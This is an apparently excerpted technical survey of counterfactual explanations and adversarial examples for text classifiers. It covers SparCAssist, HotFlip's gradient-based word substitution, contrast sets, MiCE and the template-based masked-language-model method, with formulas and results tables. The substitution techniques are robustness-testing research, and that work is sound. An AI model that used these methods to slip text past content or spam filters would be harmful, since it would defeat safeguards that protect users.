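Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse because the same procedure can produce both. Given an input x, a classifier f and a desired label y_des, the procedure looks for an input x′ that minimizes

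d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y_des).

The first term is small when x′ is close to x, the second is small when the prediction is close to the desired label, and λ sets the balance between them. If the original text is "I love this movie" and the desired label is "negative", the result might be "I hate this movie" or, for a faulty classifier, "I love this film". The formula does not distinguish between these cases because it does not include the reference label.

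Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are different. Freiesleben's example is a classifier that is always right. It would have no adversarial examples, because no edit could fool it, but it would still have counterfactual explanations, because some smallest edit would change each prediction, and the new prediction would also be right. Others equate the two. Wachter and colleagues, in an earlier paper that Freiesleben quotes, call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", and Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two "formally equivalent".

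This argument seems decisive if "adversarial" implies a wrong answer, as it normally does. Freiesleben defines an adversarial example as an input within distance ε of the original that changes the prediction and gets the wrong label. With two labels and a correct original prediction, the new prediction is wrong exactly when the reference label has not changed. With three labels, Freiesleben's definition can differ from the one in the table. In natural language inference, an edit might change the reference label from entailment to neutral and the prediction from entailment to contradiction. Freiesleben's definition includes this case, but the table's does not.

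Robeer and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by visibility. An attacker wants people to overlook the edit, while an explanation works only if they notice it. This describes the usual aims fairly but is a poor definition, because any reader can see the change from "was" to "is", and the edited text is still an adversarial example if the prediction flips.

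Counterfactually augmented data are edited texts added to a training set. Kaushik and colleagues told workers to edit each review so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The last two rules resemble SparCAssist's conditions, but SparCAssist does not require the reference label to change. A BERT classifier trained on 19,000 original reviews labelled 93.2% of original test reviews correctly and 88.3% of rewritten ones. After the researchers added about 1,700 rewritten reviews to the training data, its accuracy rose to 93.9% on rewritten reviews and stayed at 93.2% on originals.

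In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) treat these data and contrast sets as one concept with two theoretical backgrounds. They use "counterfactual" for edits that change the reference label, such as replacing "well put together" with "haphazardly put together", and "adversarial" for automatic edits that preserve the label, such as synonym swaps. Robeer and colleagues call any edited text that changes the prediction a counterfactual. In one of their examples, replacing "police" with "men" in the sentence about the solved case makes the classifier label it negative. Sen and colleagues would not count this as a counterfactual, because the writer is still pleased and so the reference label has not changed.

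Zhang and colleagues use the word "counterfactual" for all of these. They list methods for producing adversarial examples among the ways to generate counterfactuals, along with datasets written by people, and they suggest using SparCAssist's output as training data. Each training example would need its reference label, because a classifier trained on "the movie is awesome" with the flipped prediction as its label would learn the error that the test had found.

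In *NOMATTERXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2024), an alterfactual example changes irrelevant words as much as possible while the prediction stays the same, for instance by replacing "Republicans" with "Democrats". Such examples can help show that a classifier does not depend on an attribute like political affiliation.

### Contrast sets and contrast consistency

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) addresses gaps in datasets, such as SNLI's shortage of entailed sentences containing the word "sleeping". Filling every gap is infeasible, so experts edited individual test examples, called pivots, from ten datasets to produce new texts close to the originals.

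The decision boundary they have in mind is the correct one, not the classifier's. The local decision boundary around a pivot x is the set

{(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε},

where y′ is the reference label of x′, d measures the distance between two inputs and ε sets how far away an input may be. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the pivot's label. The classifier passes if its prediction equals y′ for every member of C(x). Contrast consistency is the percentage of contrast sets that it passes, and for the published figures it also has to label the pivot correctly.

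The definition needs a measure of distance, but Gardner and colleagues do not give a formula for one. They let experts judge which edits are small and meaningful. Most had helped create the original dataset, and all knew what it was meant to test. An edit typically took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took roughly 17 to 50 hours.

For each dataset, they tested a model that was among the best at the time. The scores for the first five datasets below are percentage accuracies, and the others use related measures of how well the answers match.

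| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM, whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| MATRES, the order of events in news | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| NLVR2, whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
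| DROP, counting and arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref, working out what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES, applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| UD English, which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Every model did worse on the edited examples, and the largest drop was 25.7 points, on DROP. The consistency figures are hard to compare between datasets because a single error fails a whole set and the sets differ in size. IMDb has one edited review per set, while BoolQ has almost five questions.

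For IMDb, the experts edited 488 test reviews to reverse the correct label. In one, a disappointed viewer had been "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end. The edited viewer was "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy". BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited copies. Its consistency was 77.8%, meaning that it got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. Its error rates on the originals and copies, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22.0%, so it can rarely have got both versions wrong. With only two labels and an edit that reverses the correct one, a classifier that gets exactly one version wrong has given both the same label. BERT therefore gave the same answer to both versions in about a fifth of the pairs, although the reference label had changed, a kind of failure that SparCAssist does not test for.

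BERT's accuracy fell by 4.9 points on the reviews edited by Kaushik and colleagues' online workers, about half the drop on the experts' edits of the same reviews. Both studies used the same BERT setup and training data, so the measured weakness of a classifier depends a good deal on who writes the edits.

Edited texts could also be harder for people as well as models. To check this, Gardner and colleagues took the tests themselves on four datasets, with nobody answering examples they had written. On IMDb, they scored 94.3% accuracy on original reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so greater difficulty does not explain BERT's drop. On Quoref, their score fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model, so part of the model's drop there may come from harder questions.

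A small edit can change which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs, the lowest consistency on a language-structure task. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser mostly defaulted to one of the two words and made little use of what followed "with".

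### Choosing edits with or without the classifier

Gardner and colleagues did not let their editors use a model while writing. If editors keep the examples that one model gets wrong, the test becomes a collection of that model's weaknesses, and another model may look better only because it has different weaknesses. They think even seeing a model's output influences editors. They allow testing a model on a handful of edits to find out which kinds are worth writing, as long as this is separate from the actual editing.

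They also doubt that a program could write most of these edits, because a program usually has to be able to do the task already to change a text's correct label. They leave easier edits, such as paraphrases, to automatic methods.

SparCAssist instead uses the classifier under test to choose its edits, with a limit of five replacements per sentence. This is an efficient way to find faults in one classifier, because people spend little time on edits that the classifier handles well. But the share of bad flips among these edits does not show how often the classifier fails on edits in general. Two classifiers also get different edits, so their results are not as directly comparable as scores on a shared contrast set.

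Both approaches can reveal faults in a classifier but cannot show that it has none. Gardner and colleagues kept their edited examples out of the training data because a model trained on them might learn new shortcuts.

### In what sense an edited sentence is "out of distribution"

Zhang and colleagues describe all their counterfactual instances as out-of-distribution. This is true but uninformative if the term is defined by a text's source. A tester writes the edited copy instead of drawing it from D, the distribution that produced the training data, so every edited text qualifies, however ordinary it is. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticize the standard definition and distinguish four kinds of out-of-distribution data. They warn that people who make progress on only one kind may think they have solved the general problem.

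One thing the term could mean is that the edited text is an unlikely sequence of words. Researchers can measure this with a language model's perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)).

A language model's perplexity on a text is high when the model assigns the words low probability. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained a language model on IMDb reviews and tested whether perplexity could separate original reviews from Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten ones. They report the probability that the method correctly ranks a random pair of one original and one rewritten review, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 53.5%, compared with 77.9% when Yelp reviews of businesses replaced the rewritten ones, so by this measure the rewritten reviews were almost as ordinary as the originals.

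People wrote those reviews, and automatic replacements could be clumsier. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) applied a similar test to edits by a trained generator and found that they stayed in-distribution. Texts with deleted or masked words were often out-of-distribution for a model that had not been fine-tuned for the task. SparCAssist's second condition should exclude most of the unlikely word sequences anyway, since readers would not find them plausible.

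Edited reviews can differ from unedited ones even when their wording is ordinary. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell the two apart, and it was right 77.3% of the time. Rewritten reviews may keep traces of the original opinion, such as details that a disappointed viewer would be more likely to mention.

The term can also describe text from a different source, such as Yelp instead of IMDb. Arora and colleagues call this a background shift when it mainly affects features unrelated to the label, such as when "book" replaces "movie" throughout a collection. Changing one word in a film review does not turn it into a book review, so a classifier that labels the edited copy correctly may still do badly on text from a new website.

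Some researchers define "out-of-distribution" by the classifier's performance. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) discusses calling a set of inputs out-of-distribution if accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also uses accuracy as a proxy, and reports that altered inputs became much less out-of-distribution for models trained on such inputs. Under this definition, calling edited text out-of-distribution cannot explain why a classifier fails on it, because the text is called that due to the failure.

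For testing, the most useful definition of a counterfactual instance is an edited text that fills a gap in the data, such as "the movie is awesome" in a collection of past-tense reviews. Some edits don't fill a gap, such as replacing "movie" with "film" in IMDb reviews, where both words are common. The training data for an IMDb classifier includes many sentences like "I love this film", so if the classifier labels that sentence negative, unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the error.

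## How counterfactual instances are generated by replacing words

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 ways to replace one word in a 20-word sentence and about 170 billion ways to replace two. Most of the results are nonsense, and running the classifier on all of them would take too long. A program that generates counterfactual instances must therefore limit both which words it replaces and which replacements it tries.

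SparCAssist does this in six steps. The user supplies a classifier and a dataset, whose texts do not need labels.

1. The tool picks a text from the dataset at random.
2. A separate model, ExPred, marks the text's rationale, the words it selects as the grounds for the label. The tool may replace only these words.
3. The tool scores the position of each rationale word to find where a replacement is likely to have the most effect.
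4. At each promising position, it proposes a word that should lower the loss for the opposite label.
5. It runs the classifier on the proposals and keeps the single replacement with the lowest actual loss.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 on the edited text until the prediction flips or it has replaced five words.

The loss for the opposite label is the loss the classifier would have if that label were correct. With two labels, the prediction flips when this loss falls below −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

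Zhang and colleagues illustrate the steps with the sentence "I love this movie". ExPred marks "love" and "movie", which receive position scores of 0.9 and 0.05. The tool therefore replaces "love" with "hate". Zhang and colleagues based the limit of five replacements on their experience with the tool and report no experiment comparing it with other limits.

Each round builds on the last, so an early replacement stays in the text even if a later one would have flipped the prediction alone. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) describe a related tool in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* and acknowledge that it cannot guarantee the smallest possible edit either. A tester can check a finished copy for unnecessary replacements by restoring the original words one at a time and rerunning the classifier, which also helps show which replacement caused the flip.

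### How ExPred selects the rationale

*Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again* (Zhang, Rudra and Anand, 2021) defines a rationale as a part of the text that is short but sufficient for a correct prediction. Its model, ExPred, learns to select rationales from both labels and human-marked rationales, while earlier models that select rationales usually learned from only one of the two.

In its first stage, BERT converts the text into numbers that feed two small networks. One predicts the label of the text, and the other gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale. Training adjusts BERT and both networks together to minimize

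L = L_task + λ L_exp.

L_task is the cross-entropy loss for the label. L_exp is a weighted average, over all the words, of the cross-entropy loss for predicting whether each word belongs to the rationale. Rationale words are usually a minority, so a network could get a low L_exp by marking no words. The researchers therefore gave errors on rationale words more weight in passages where such words were rarer. λ sets the balance between the two losses. They set it to 5 for film reviews and found that label predictions worsened quickly when it rose above about 50.

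The second stage is a separate BERT classifier that receives only the rationale. ExPred replaces each word outside the rationale with a period, which keeps the selected words in their original positions, so "I love this movie" becomes ". love . movie". The researchers trained this stage only on texts that the first stage had labelled correctly, to limit the effect of bad rationales. Because the second classifier does not receive the replaced words, its prediction cannot depend on them directly. The classifier under test is a different model and may rely on words ExPred left out.

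In the training data for film reviews, annotators had marked passages supporting each review's label. *Why do you think that?* (2020) lists 1,600 reviews in this dataset, with an average of 8.7 marked passages each. The annotators did not have to mark every supporting passage, so some relevant words count as irrelevant in training. Other researchers later marked the test reviews more thoroughly.

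ExPred predicted the labels of film reviews with a macro F1 of 0.915. This score balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and has a maximum of 1. A classifier given the full reviews scored 0.894, and one trained on the human-marked passages scored 0.899. ExPred's rationales matched people's less closely. People had marked 61% of the words it selected, but it selected only 28% of the words they had marked. Its rationales averaged 86 words, while people's averaged 241.

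Film reviews had the weakest agreement of the study's three tasks. On fact checking, the two percentages were 83% and 91%. The short rationales for reviews were evidently enough to predict the label, but SparCAssist's default setting excludes many words that a reader would consider relevant. Users can mark other words by hand, and would probably need to do so to change "was" to "is", since a model trained on human rationales is more likely to select "awesome" than the verb.

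Blanking out words can also change the test's result. Zhang and colleagues define the predicted label as M(x ⊙ m), where M is the classifier, x is the sentence and m is a list of ones and zeros that keeps the rationale words and removes the rest. Their diagram shows "_ love _ movie _" edited to "_ hate _ movie _". ExPred's second stage was trained on texts like these, but a user's own classifier probably was not. The edit may change that classifier's answer on the fragment but not on the full sentence, or the reverse. A tester should run the classifier again on the complete edited sentence, and on the whole review if that is what the deployed classifier will receive.

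### HotFlip: choosing words with the gradient

SparCAssist has two methods for steps 3 and 4. The first is HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) developed mainly to fool classifiers that process text character by character. In one of their examples, changing "a mood of optimism" to "a mooP of optimism" in a news report about Soweto's anniversary changed the predicted topic from world news (57% probability) to science and technology (95%). Such edits hardly affected people, whose median accuracy was 87.5% on the original reports and 85.7% on the altered ones.

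HotFlip uses an input gradient to estimate the effect of a replacement without running the classifier on the new text. For whole words, the estimate is

change in loss ≈ g · (e_new − e_old),

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new words, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the old word's embedding. The dot means that corresponding numbers are multiplied and the products added. The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as if it continued to change at its current rate all the way from the old word to the new one. AllenNLP's *hotflip*, part of an open-source language-processing library, tries to take the candidate embeddings from the tested model itself.

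Suppose a classifier labels "the movie was awesome" positive and, for simplicity, each word's embedding has only two numbers. If the gradient of the loss for "negative" with respect to the embedding of "was" is (−1.0, 0.5), then slightly raising the embedding's first number would lower this loss, and slightly raising the second would increase it.

| Word | Embedding | Difference from "was" | Estimated change in loss |
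|---|---|---|---|
| was | (0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| is | (0.5, −0.1) | (0.3, −0.2) | (−1.0 × 0.3) + (0.5 × −0.2) = −0.4 |
| seems | (0.1, 0.4) | (−0.1, 0.3) | (−1.0 × −0.1) + (0.5 × 0.3) = +0.25 |

HotFlip chooses "is" because it has the lowest estimated loss for "negative". Whether this replacement flips the prediction depends on the probability the classifier first gave "negative". If that probability was 0.40, the loss would fall from about 0.92 to 0.52, which would raise the probability to 0.60 and flip the prediction. If it was 0.30, the loss would fall from 1.20 to 0.80, which would raise the probability only to 0.45, so the tool would need to replace another word.

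Zhang and colleagues correctly state in their description of step 4 that the tool minimizes the loss for the alternative label, but their printed formula has the opposite sign. Under the formula, the tool would select the word with the maximum product of the gradient and the new embedding. The formula can omit the old embedding because it is the same for every candidate at a given position. In the example, this product is −0.55 for "is" and 0.10 for "seems", so taking the maximum would select "seems" and make a flip less likely.

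The maximum in the formula may come from the original HotFlip, which maximizes the loss for the correct label. With two labels, raising the loss for one lowers the loss for the other, and the two gradients point in opposite directions, so maximizing the first loss selects the same word as minimizing the second. With three or more labels, the two methods can select different words, because raising the loss for the original label does not determine which other label the classifier will choose.

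HotFlip's main advantage is speed. It estimates the effect of all 600,000 single-word replacements in a 20-word sentence with one run of the classifier and one gradient computation. For longer edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues use beam search, which keeps and extends a fixed number of the best partial edits at each step. With ten partial edits and up to five replacements, this takes about 50 runs and 50 gradient computations. Running the classifier on every possible replacement at each step would take about 30 million runs. SparCAssist's HotFlip method also uses beam search, although its fifth step passes only one edited text to the next round.

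The estimates can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while a new word's embedding may be far from the old one. Between the two embeddings, the loss can fall and then rise again. In step 5, SparCAssist therefore computes the actual loss for each shortlisted replacement. This removes words that the estimate ranked too high, but it cannot recover good words that were ranked too low to make the shortlist.

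A similar problem can arise when SparCAssist ranks positions. It scores each position by the product g · e_old. By the same approximation, setting the old word's embedding to zero would change the loss by −g · e_old, so a high score identifies a word whose removal should bring the classifier closer to the opposite label. This fits the scores of 0.9 for "love" and 0.05 for "movie". But removing a word can have a different effect from replacing it. In the two-number example, "was" scores −0.15, which suggests that removing it would slightly raise the loss, even though replacing it with "is" should lower the loss by 0.4. If the tool kept only the highest-scoring positions, it might never try this replacement. The original HotFlip avoids the problem by comparing all combinations of position and replacement.

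### How few replacements survive strict limits

Changing a letter usually leaves a word recognizable, but replacing a whole word can easily change what a sentence means. To find wrong predictions with word replacements, Ebrahimi and colleagues added rules intended to preserve the meaning:

- The embeddings of the two words had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. This measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.
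- The words had to be the same part of speech.
- HotFlip could not replace stop words, which are very common words such as "the", or exchange two forms of the same word.

They tested a small neural network trained on SST, the collection of film-review sentences behind SST-2. Under these rules, they could create only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the test sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, a scathing review says that "Enigma" is a good name for such an obtuse film. Replacing "good" with "terrific" made the classifier label the review positive, although the writer's opinion of the film had not changed.

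Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that such examples pose less of a threat to word-level classifiers. The result suggests that this classifier was fairly stable under a narrow set of edits, but the rules also exclude many harmless edits. Changing "was" to "is" would break the last rule twice, since "was" is a stop word and both words are forms of "be". The 2% therefore does not count failures like the one in SparCAssist's opening example. The rules also do not guarantee that an edit preserves the meaning. Another of the 41 examples replaces "exudes" with "infuses" in a sentence about an actor's lack of charm, making the sentence hard to understand.

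SparCAssist's description includes no such rules. Its HotFlip method can choose any token in the vocabulary, including "hate" as a replacement for "love" or a word fragment that makes no sense in context, so people have to sort the results. *OutFlip* (2021) adds the first two limits, on similarity and part of speech, to its HotFlip formula. Developers who want fewer edits to review could add them to SparCAssist's search.

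### Filling a blank with the opposite label in the prompt

SparCAssist's second method uses RoBERTa, the masked language model, to propose words. It hides one rationale word and puts the sentence into a template that names the opposite label. For a positive review, the input might be:

"this movie is ___" the sentiment of this review is "negative".

The tool blanks out each rationale word separately and fills the blank with the token to which RoBERTa assigns the highest probability. All positions start with the same score because this method has no gradient to rank them, so a sentence with three rationale words produces three candidates per round. The tool then runs the classifier on these candidates and keeps the one with the lowest loss for the opposite label.

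Naming the label makes some words more likely than they would be in the sentence alone. If the model's probabilities were fully consistent, they would follow Bayes' rule:

p(word | sentence, label) ∝ p(word | sentence) × p(label | sentence, word).

The first factor on the right is larger for words that fit the sentence, and the second is larger for words that make the named label likely. Suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 0.20 in "this movie is ___" and "terrible" only 0.02. If the probability that the review is negative is 0.02 with "great" and 0.95 with "terrible", the products are 0.004 and 0.019, so "terrible" scores higher. Changing "was" to "is" would barely change the second factor, because the tense of the verb is almost unrelated to whether a review is negative.

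MiCE provides some evidence for this effect. To edit a text, it hides several words chosen using the tested classifier's gradients, puts the opposite label in front and has a language model called T5 fill the gaps. Ross and colleagues first trained T5 to restore hidden words in texts that had their own labels in front. They then tried leaving out the label during training, editing or both, and measured the edits on IMDb reviews. The size of an edit is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the length of the original.

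| Label given during training | Opposite label given during editing | Average edit size |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 36.9% |
| No | Yes | 36.2% |
| Yes | No | 32.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 17.3% |

At least 99.4% of the reviews flipped in every condition, but the full method needed edits less than half as large as those made without labels. Naming the label only during editing made almost no difference. SparCAssist is closest to that condition, because it names the label in the prompt but uses RoBERTa without further training. Its template might still work better than T5's prefix, since it states the label in the kind of ordinary English sentence RoBERTa could have learned from. Zhang and colleagues do not test this, but a tester could run the same sentences through the template with and without the label and compare the proposed words.

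Ross and colleagues also examined 902 edits that each changed no more than 5% of a review, to find which words MiCE added and removed unusually often. To make a prediction negative, it tended to insert "awful", "disappointed" and "annoying" and to remove "enjoyable". Most of these edits would also change what a reader believes the reviewer thought. MiCE also removed high ratings such as "8/10" and inserted low numbers. In one enthusiastic review, changing "7/10" to "4/10" was enough to make the classifier predict "negative". Naming the opposite label can therefore expose a shortcut that is strongly associated with that label.

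Zhang and colleagues' second method works differently from Polyjuice, although they describe it as the masked-language-model algorithm used in Polyjuice. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), Polyjuice is a version of the text generator GPT-2 trained on existing sets of counterfactual texts. It generates edits without using the classifier being tested, and users can then select the ones that change the prediction most.

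### The two methods find different faults

HotFlip ranks replacement words by their estimated effect on the tested classifier, regardless of their meaning. If the classifier has learned to associate "film" with negative reviews, the gradient can lead HotFlip to replace "movie" with "film", even if the developer never suspected this association. If the classifier relies mainly on words that express an opinion, HotFlip is more likely to replace "love" with "hate", and the classifier will be right to change its prediction. The replacements therefore depend on what the classifier has learned, but many of them may be too strange for a reader to judge.

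The template method can choose only among the words to which RoBERTa assigns the highest probability given the opposite label. Many of these words will change the reference label along with the prediction, as when "terrible" replaces "awesome". A classifier that relied on the verb's tense could still pass many such tests.

The template method is better suited to finding classifiers that react to a word's tone and ignore its role in the sentence. For example, if ExPred marks "great" in "a great loss drives the hero of this wonderful film" and RoBERTa replaces it with "terrible", the sentence still praises the film. A negative prediction would then be wrong, and the edited sentence would be natural enough for a reader to recognize the error. HotFlip could find the same replacement, but might first choose a stranger word with a larger effect.

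It is possible to use a masked language model without pushing it towards the opposite label. TIGTEC, a tool that Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023) present in a paper of the same name, hides an important word and considers several of the model's most likely replacements, without naming a label in the prompt. For a target label y, it gives each edited text x′ the cost

−(p(y | x′) − α d(x′, x)),

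where p is the classifier's probability for the target label, d measures how far the meaning has moved from the original text x, and α sets the weight of that distance. Lower costs are better. In "the movie ___ awesome", this approach could propose "is" because it fits, then select it if the tested classifier reacts to it. The distance term favours such a replacement over one that reverses the meaning, provided both raise the target probability by similar amounts. TIGTEC also keeps rejected edits in a queue and can return to them later, which SparCAssist's six steps do not allow.

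The methods also differ in the access they need to the classifier. HotFlip requires its gradients and embeddings. Developers testing their own neural network usually have both, but a company that uses a model only through another company's interface does not. The template method needs only the probability of each label, which the tool can use to compute the loss. If the interface returns only the predicted label, a tester can still try RoBERTa's suggestions and check whether any of them flips the prediction. But if no single replacement does, the tester can't compute the loss to choose which one to keep for the next round.

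## Plausibility and the correct label

A flip is a fault only if the new label is wrong, and Zhang and colleagues leave that decision to SparCAssist's users. The users judge whether each edited text is plausible and meaningful, and whether the prediction is right. They rate the prediction from 1 to 5, and the risk score formula uses only that rating.

A plausible text, again, is one that a reader would believe a person wrote. In one place, Zhang and colleagues ask whether the text is "natural" instead of "meaningful"; a workable reading of "meaningful" is that a reader can tell what the text says. The three judgements can differ, as they do for these possible inputs to a classifier of film reviews:

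| Text | Plausible? | Meaningful? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the movie is awesome" | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| "the movie were awesome" | Yes in a hasty comment, no in a newspaper | Yes | Positive |
| "the movie was Tuesday" | Hardly | No | None |
| "asdfgh", typed into a compulsory comment box | Yes | No | None |
| A recipe for mushroom risotto | Yes | Yes | None |

*The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) gives the example of a recipe. The recipe makes sense, but it isn't about a film, so neither "positive" nor "negative" is correct. A classifier with only these two labels must still output one. If a user gives that prediction a low rating because the text is absurd or off the subject, the risk score rises even though no available label was correct. Testers can avoid this by asking users to rate a prediction only when a reader has said that the text has a correct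 label.

### Failures on garbled text

Some of HotFlip's edits are nonsense. One view is that failures on such text are irrelevant to deployment risk because nobody will submit it. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) comes close to this view by defining plausible changes as those that are realistic and stay within the distribution of the training inputs. Taken strictly, that definition excludes too much, because it would rule out "the movie is awesome" for a classifier trained on past-tense reviews, although anyone might write it.

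The opposing view is that garbled text still shows where the decision boundary lies. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on edits that flip the prediction because the edited texts lie just across the boundary and are the most likely to expose a risk. A nonsensical edit can also lead to a real fault. For example, replacing "was" with "2" might make a classifier label "the movie 2 awesome" negative. Few people would write that, but many would write "part 2 was awesome". The edit has led the tester to an error that matters if the classifier labels this sentence negative too, but to nothing useful if it labels the sentence correctly.

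Real text can also be messy. People mistype, dictate to unreliable software and paste in machine translations, and spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Readers can often still understand such text, as they did with the altered letters in the original HotFlip experiments. A classifier's failure on text that readers understand matters, and a developer can check a sample of real inputs to see how often similar text arrives. Text that readers can't understand has no correct label, however often it arrives, so the best the system can do is set it aside.

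### "The King is Naked"

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska have a broader objection. They argue that robustness to word substitution is the wrong goal for language, even when the substitutions are plausible. Researchers took the idea from image classification, where a tiny change to every pixel leaves a picture looking the same. Applied to text, it requires that

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, x is the list of word embeddings and ε is a small distance. Almost none of the points within that distance correspond to words, so a classifier can fail because of a point that no text could produce.

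Checking only the points that are words removes this problem but leaves others. "Good" and "bad" can have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, so a rule that neighbouring words must receive the same label can require a wrong answer. Substitution also covers very little of what people can write. A classifier that correctly classifies "the film was nice" and every other close variant of "the movie was good" may still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller".

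La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose semantic robustness instead. A linguistic rule, such as negating a sentence, turns a text into a set of new texts with known labels. The classifier is robust to the rule if its average performance on those texts is at least p − τ, where p is its performance on the ordinary task and τ is a small allowance. The definition relies on an ideal judge, or oracle, that correctly labels every text belonging to the task and rejects all others. In practice, people have to make these judgments.

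To test the idea, they trained 20 small networks of each of four types on the SST-2 film-review sentences and fine-tuned one BERT model. They then filled in templates with known labels, such as "This [thriller] movie is not [very] [bad]", which is positive. Other templates mixed praise with criticism or used sarcasm. The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Classifier | SST-2 test set | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
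|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 89.9 | 40.3 | 47.1 | 51.4 |
| Convolutional | 90.8 | 40.3 | 49.9 | 46.8 |
| LSTM, which reads words in order | 91.0 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 55.8 |
| Self-attention | 89.6 | 47.9 | 54.9 | 52.4 |
| BERT | 90 | 79.3 | 69.7 | 84.5 |

The small networks scored at about chance level or worse on the templates, although their test accuracy matched BERT's. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that BERT's advantage comes mainly from its pretraining. BERT's scores also depended on who wrote the sentences. On examples that other researchers had collected, its accuracy was 85.5% for negation, 60.2% for mixed sentiment and 71.1% for sarcasm.

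They also trained networks to resist small changes in the embeddings. The method, interval bound propagation, computes the range of outputs that a network could give for any point near the input and penalizes ranges that include a wrong answer. This training did not consistently improve accuracy. For fully connected networks, accuracy on mixed sentiment fell from 47.1% to 29.2% at the smaller of two values of ε. For convolutional networks, accuracy on negation rose from 37.5% to 49.5%, which is still no better than guessing. The values of ε were only 0.001 and 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 across. Regions that small probably contain few words besides the original, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks trained to withstand real substitutions.

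Training on examples of negation raised accuracy on the negation templates from 47.7% to 63.9% for LSTMs and from 47.9% to 59.5% for self-attention networks, but did not help the two simpler types of network.

These results show that a classifier can be robust to tiny changes and still mishandle negation. Substitution tests are still useful, because a classifier that handled negation perfectly but changed its answer when "is" replaced "was" would be faulty. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's own definition allows word substitution as one of many linguistic rules. SparCAssist also avoids the problem with "good" and "bad", since its users decide whether the label should have changed. The objection about coverage still applies to it, because replacing words one for one cannot produce most paraphrases.

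### Edits written by large language models

A large language model can rewrite a whole sentence, which allows a wider range of tests. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) gave several models a text and its correct label and asked for minimal changes that would make the text harder to classify without changing the label. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contained no worked examples. The researchers then ran the edited texts through three DistilBERT classifiers, one each for IMDb reviews, SNLI sentence pairs and AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy.

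| Writer of the edits | IMDb | SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 93.4 | 86.3 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.4 | 80.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4 | 92.7 | 73.0 | 94.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 57.4 | 93.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 84.8 | 48.6 | 93.5 |

The same SNLI classifier looks fairly sound or very poor depending on which model wrote the test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that some of GPT-4o's edits were too easy, since the classifiers did better on them than on the originals. The low scores are also ambiguous, because nobody checked that the edited texts had kept their labels. If Llama 2 turned a contradiction into a neutral pair by mistake, a classifier that answered "neutral" would be right but be marked wrong. Llama 2 13B also made the largest changes to the SNLI pairs, which gave it more chances to alter the label.

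Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using a language model to find the broad kinds of text on which a classifier fails, then having people write more examples of each kind. This reduces the amount of human work without relying on the language model's labels for the final result.

### Flip rate, closeness and fluency

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used language models to write edits that should flip a classifier's prediction. McAleese and Keane compared this approach with three older generators on 1,000 SST-2 sentences, using a BERT classifier. One of these generators, CLOSS, combines the ideas behind SparCAssist's two methods. It uses a masked language model to propose words that fit and gradients to help estimate which of them will affect the classifier. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and lower perplexity means more predictable wording.

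| Generator | Predictions flipped | Similarity to original | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 |
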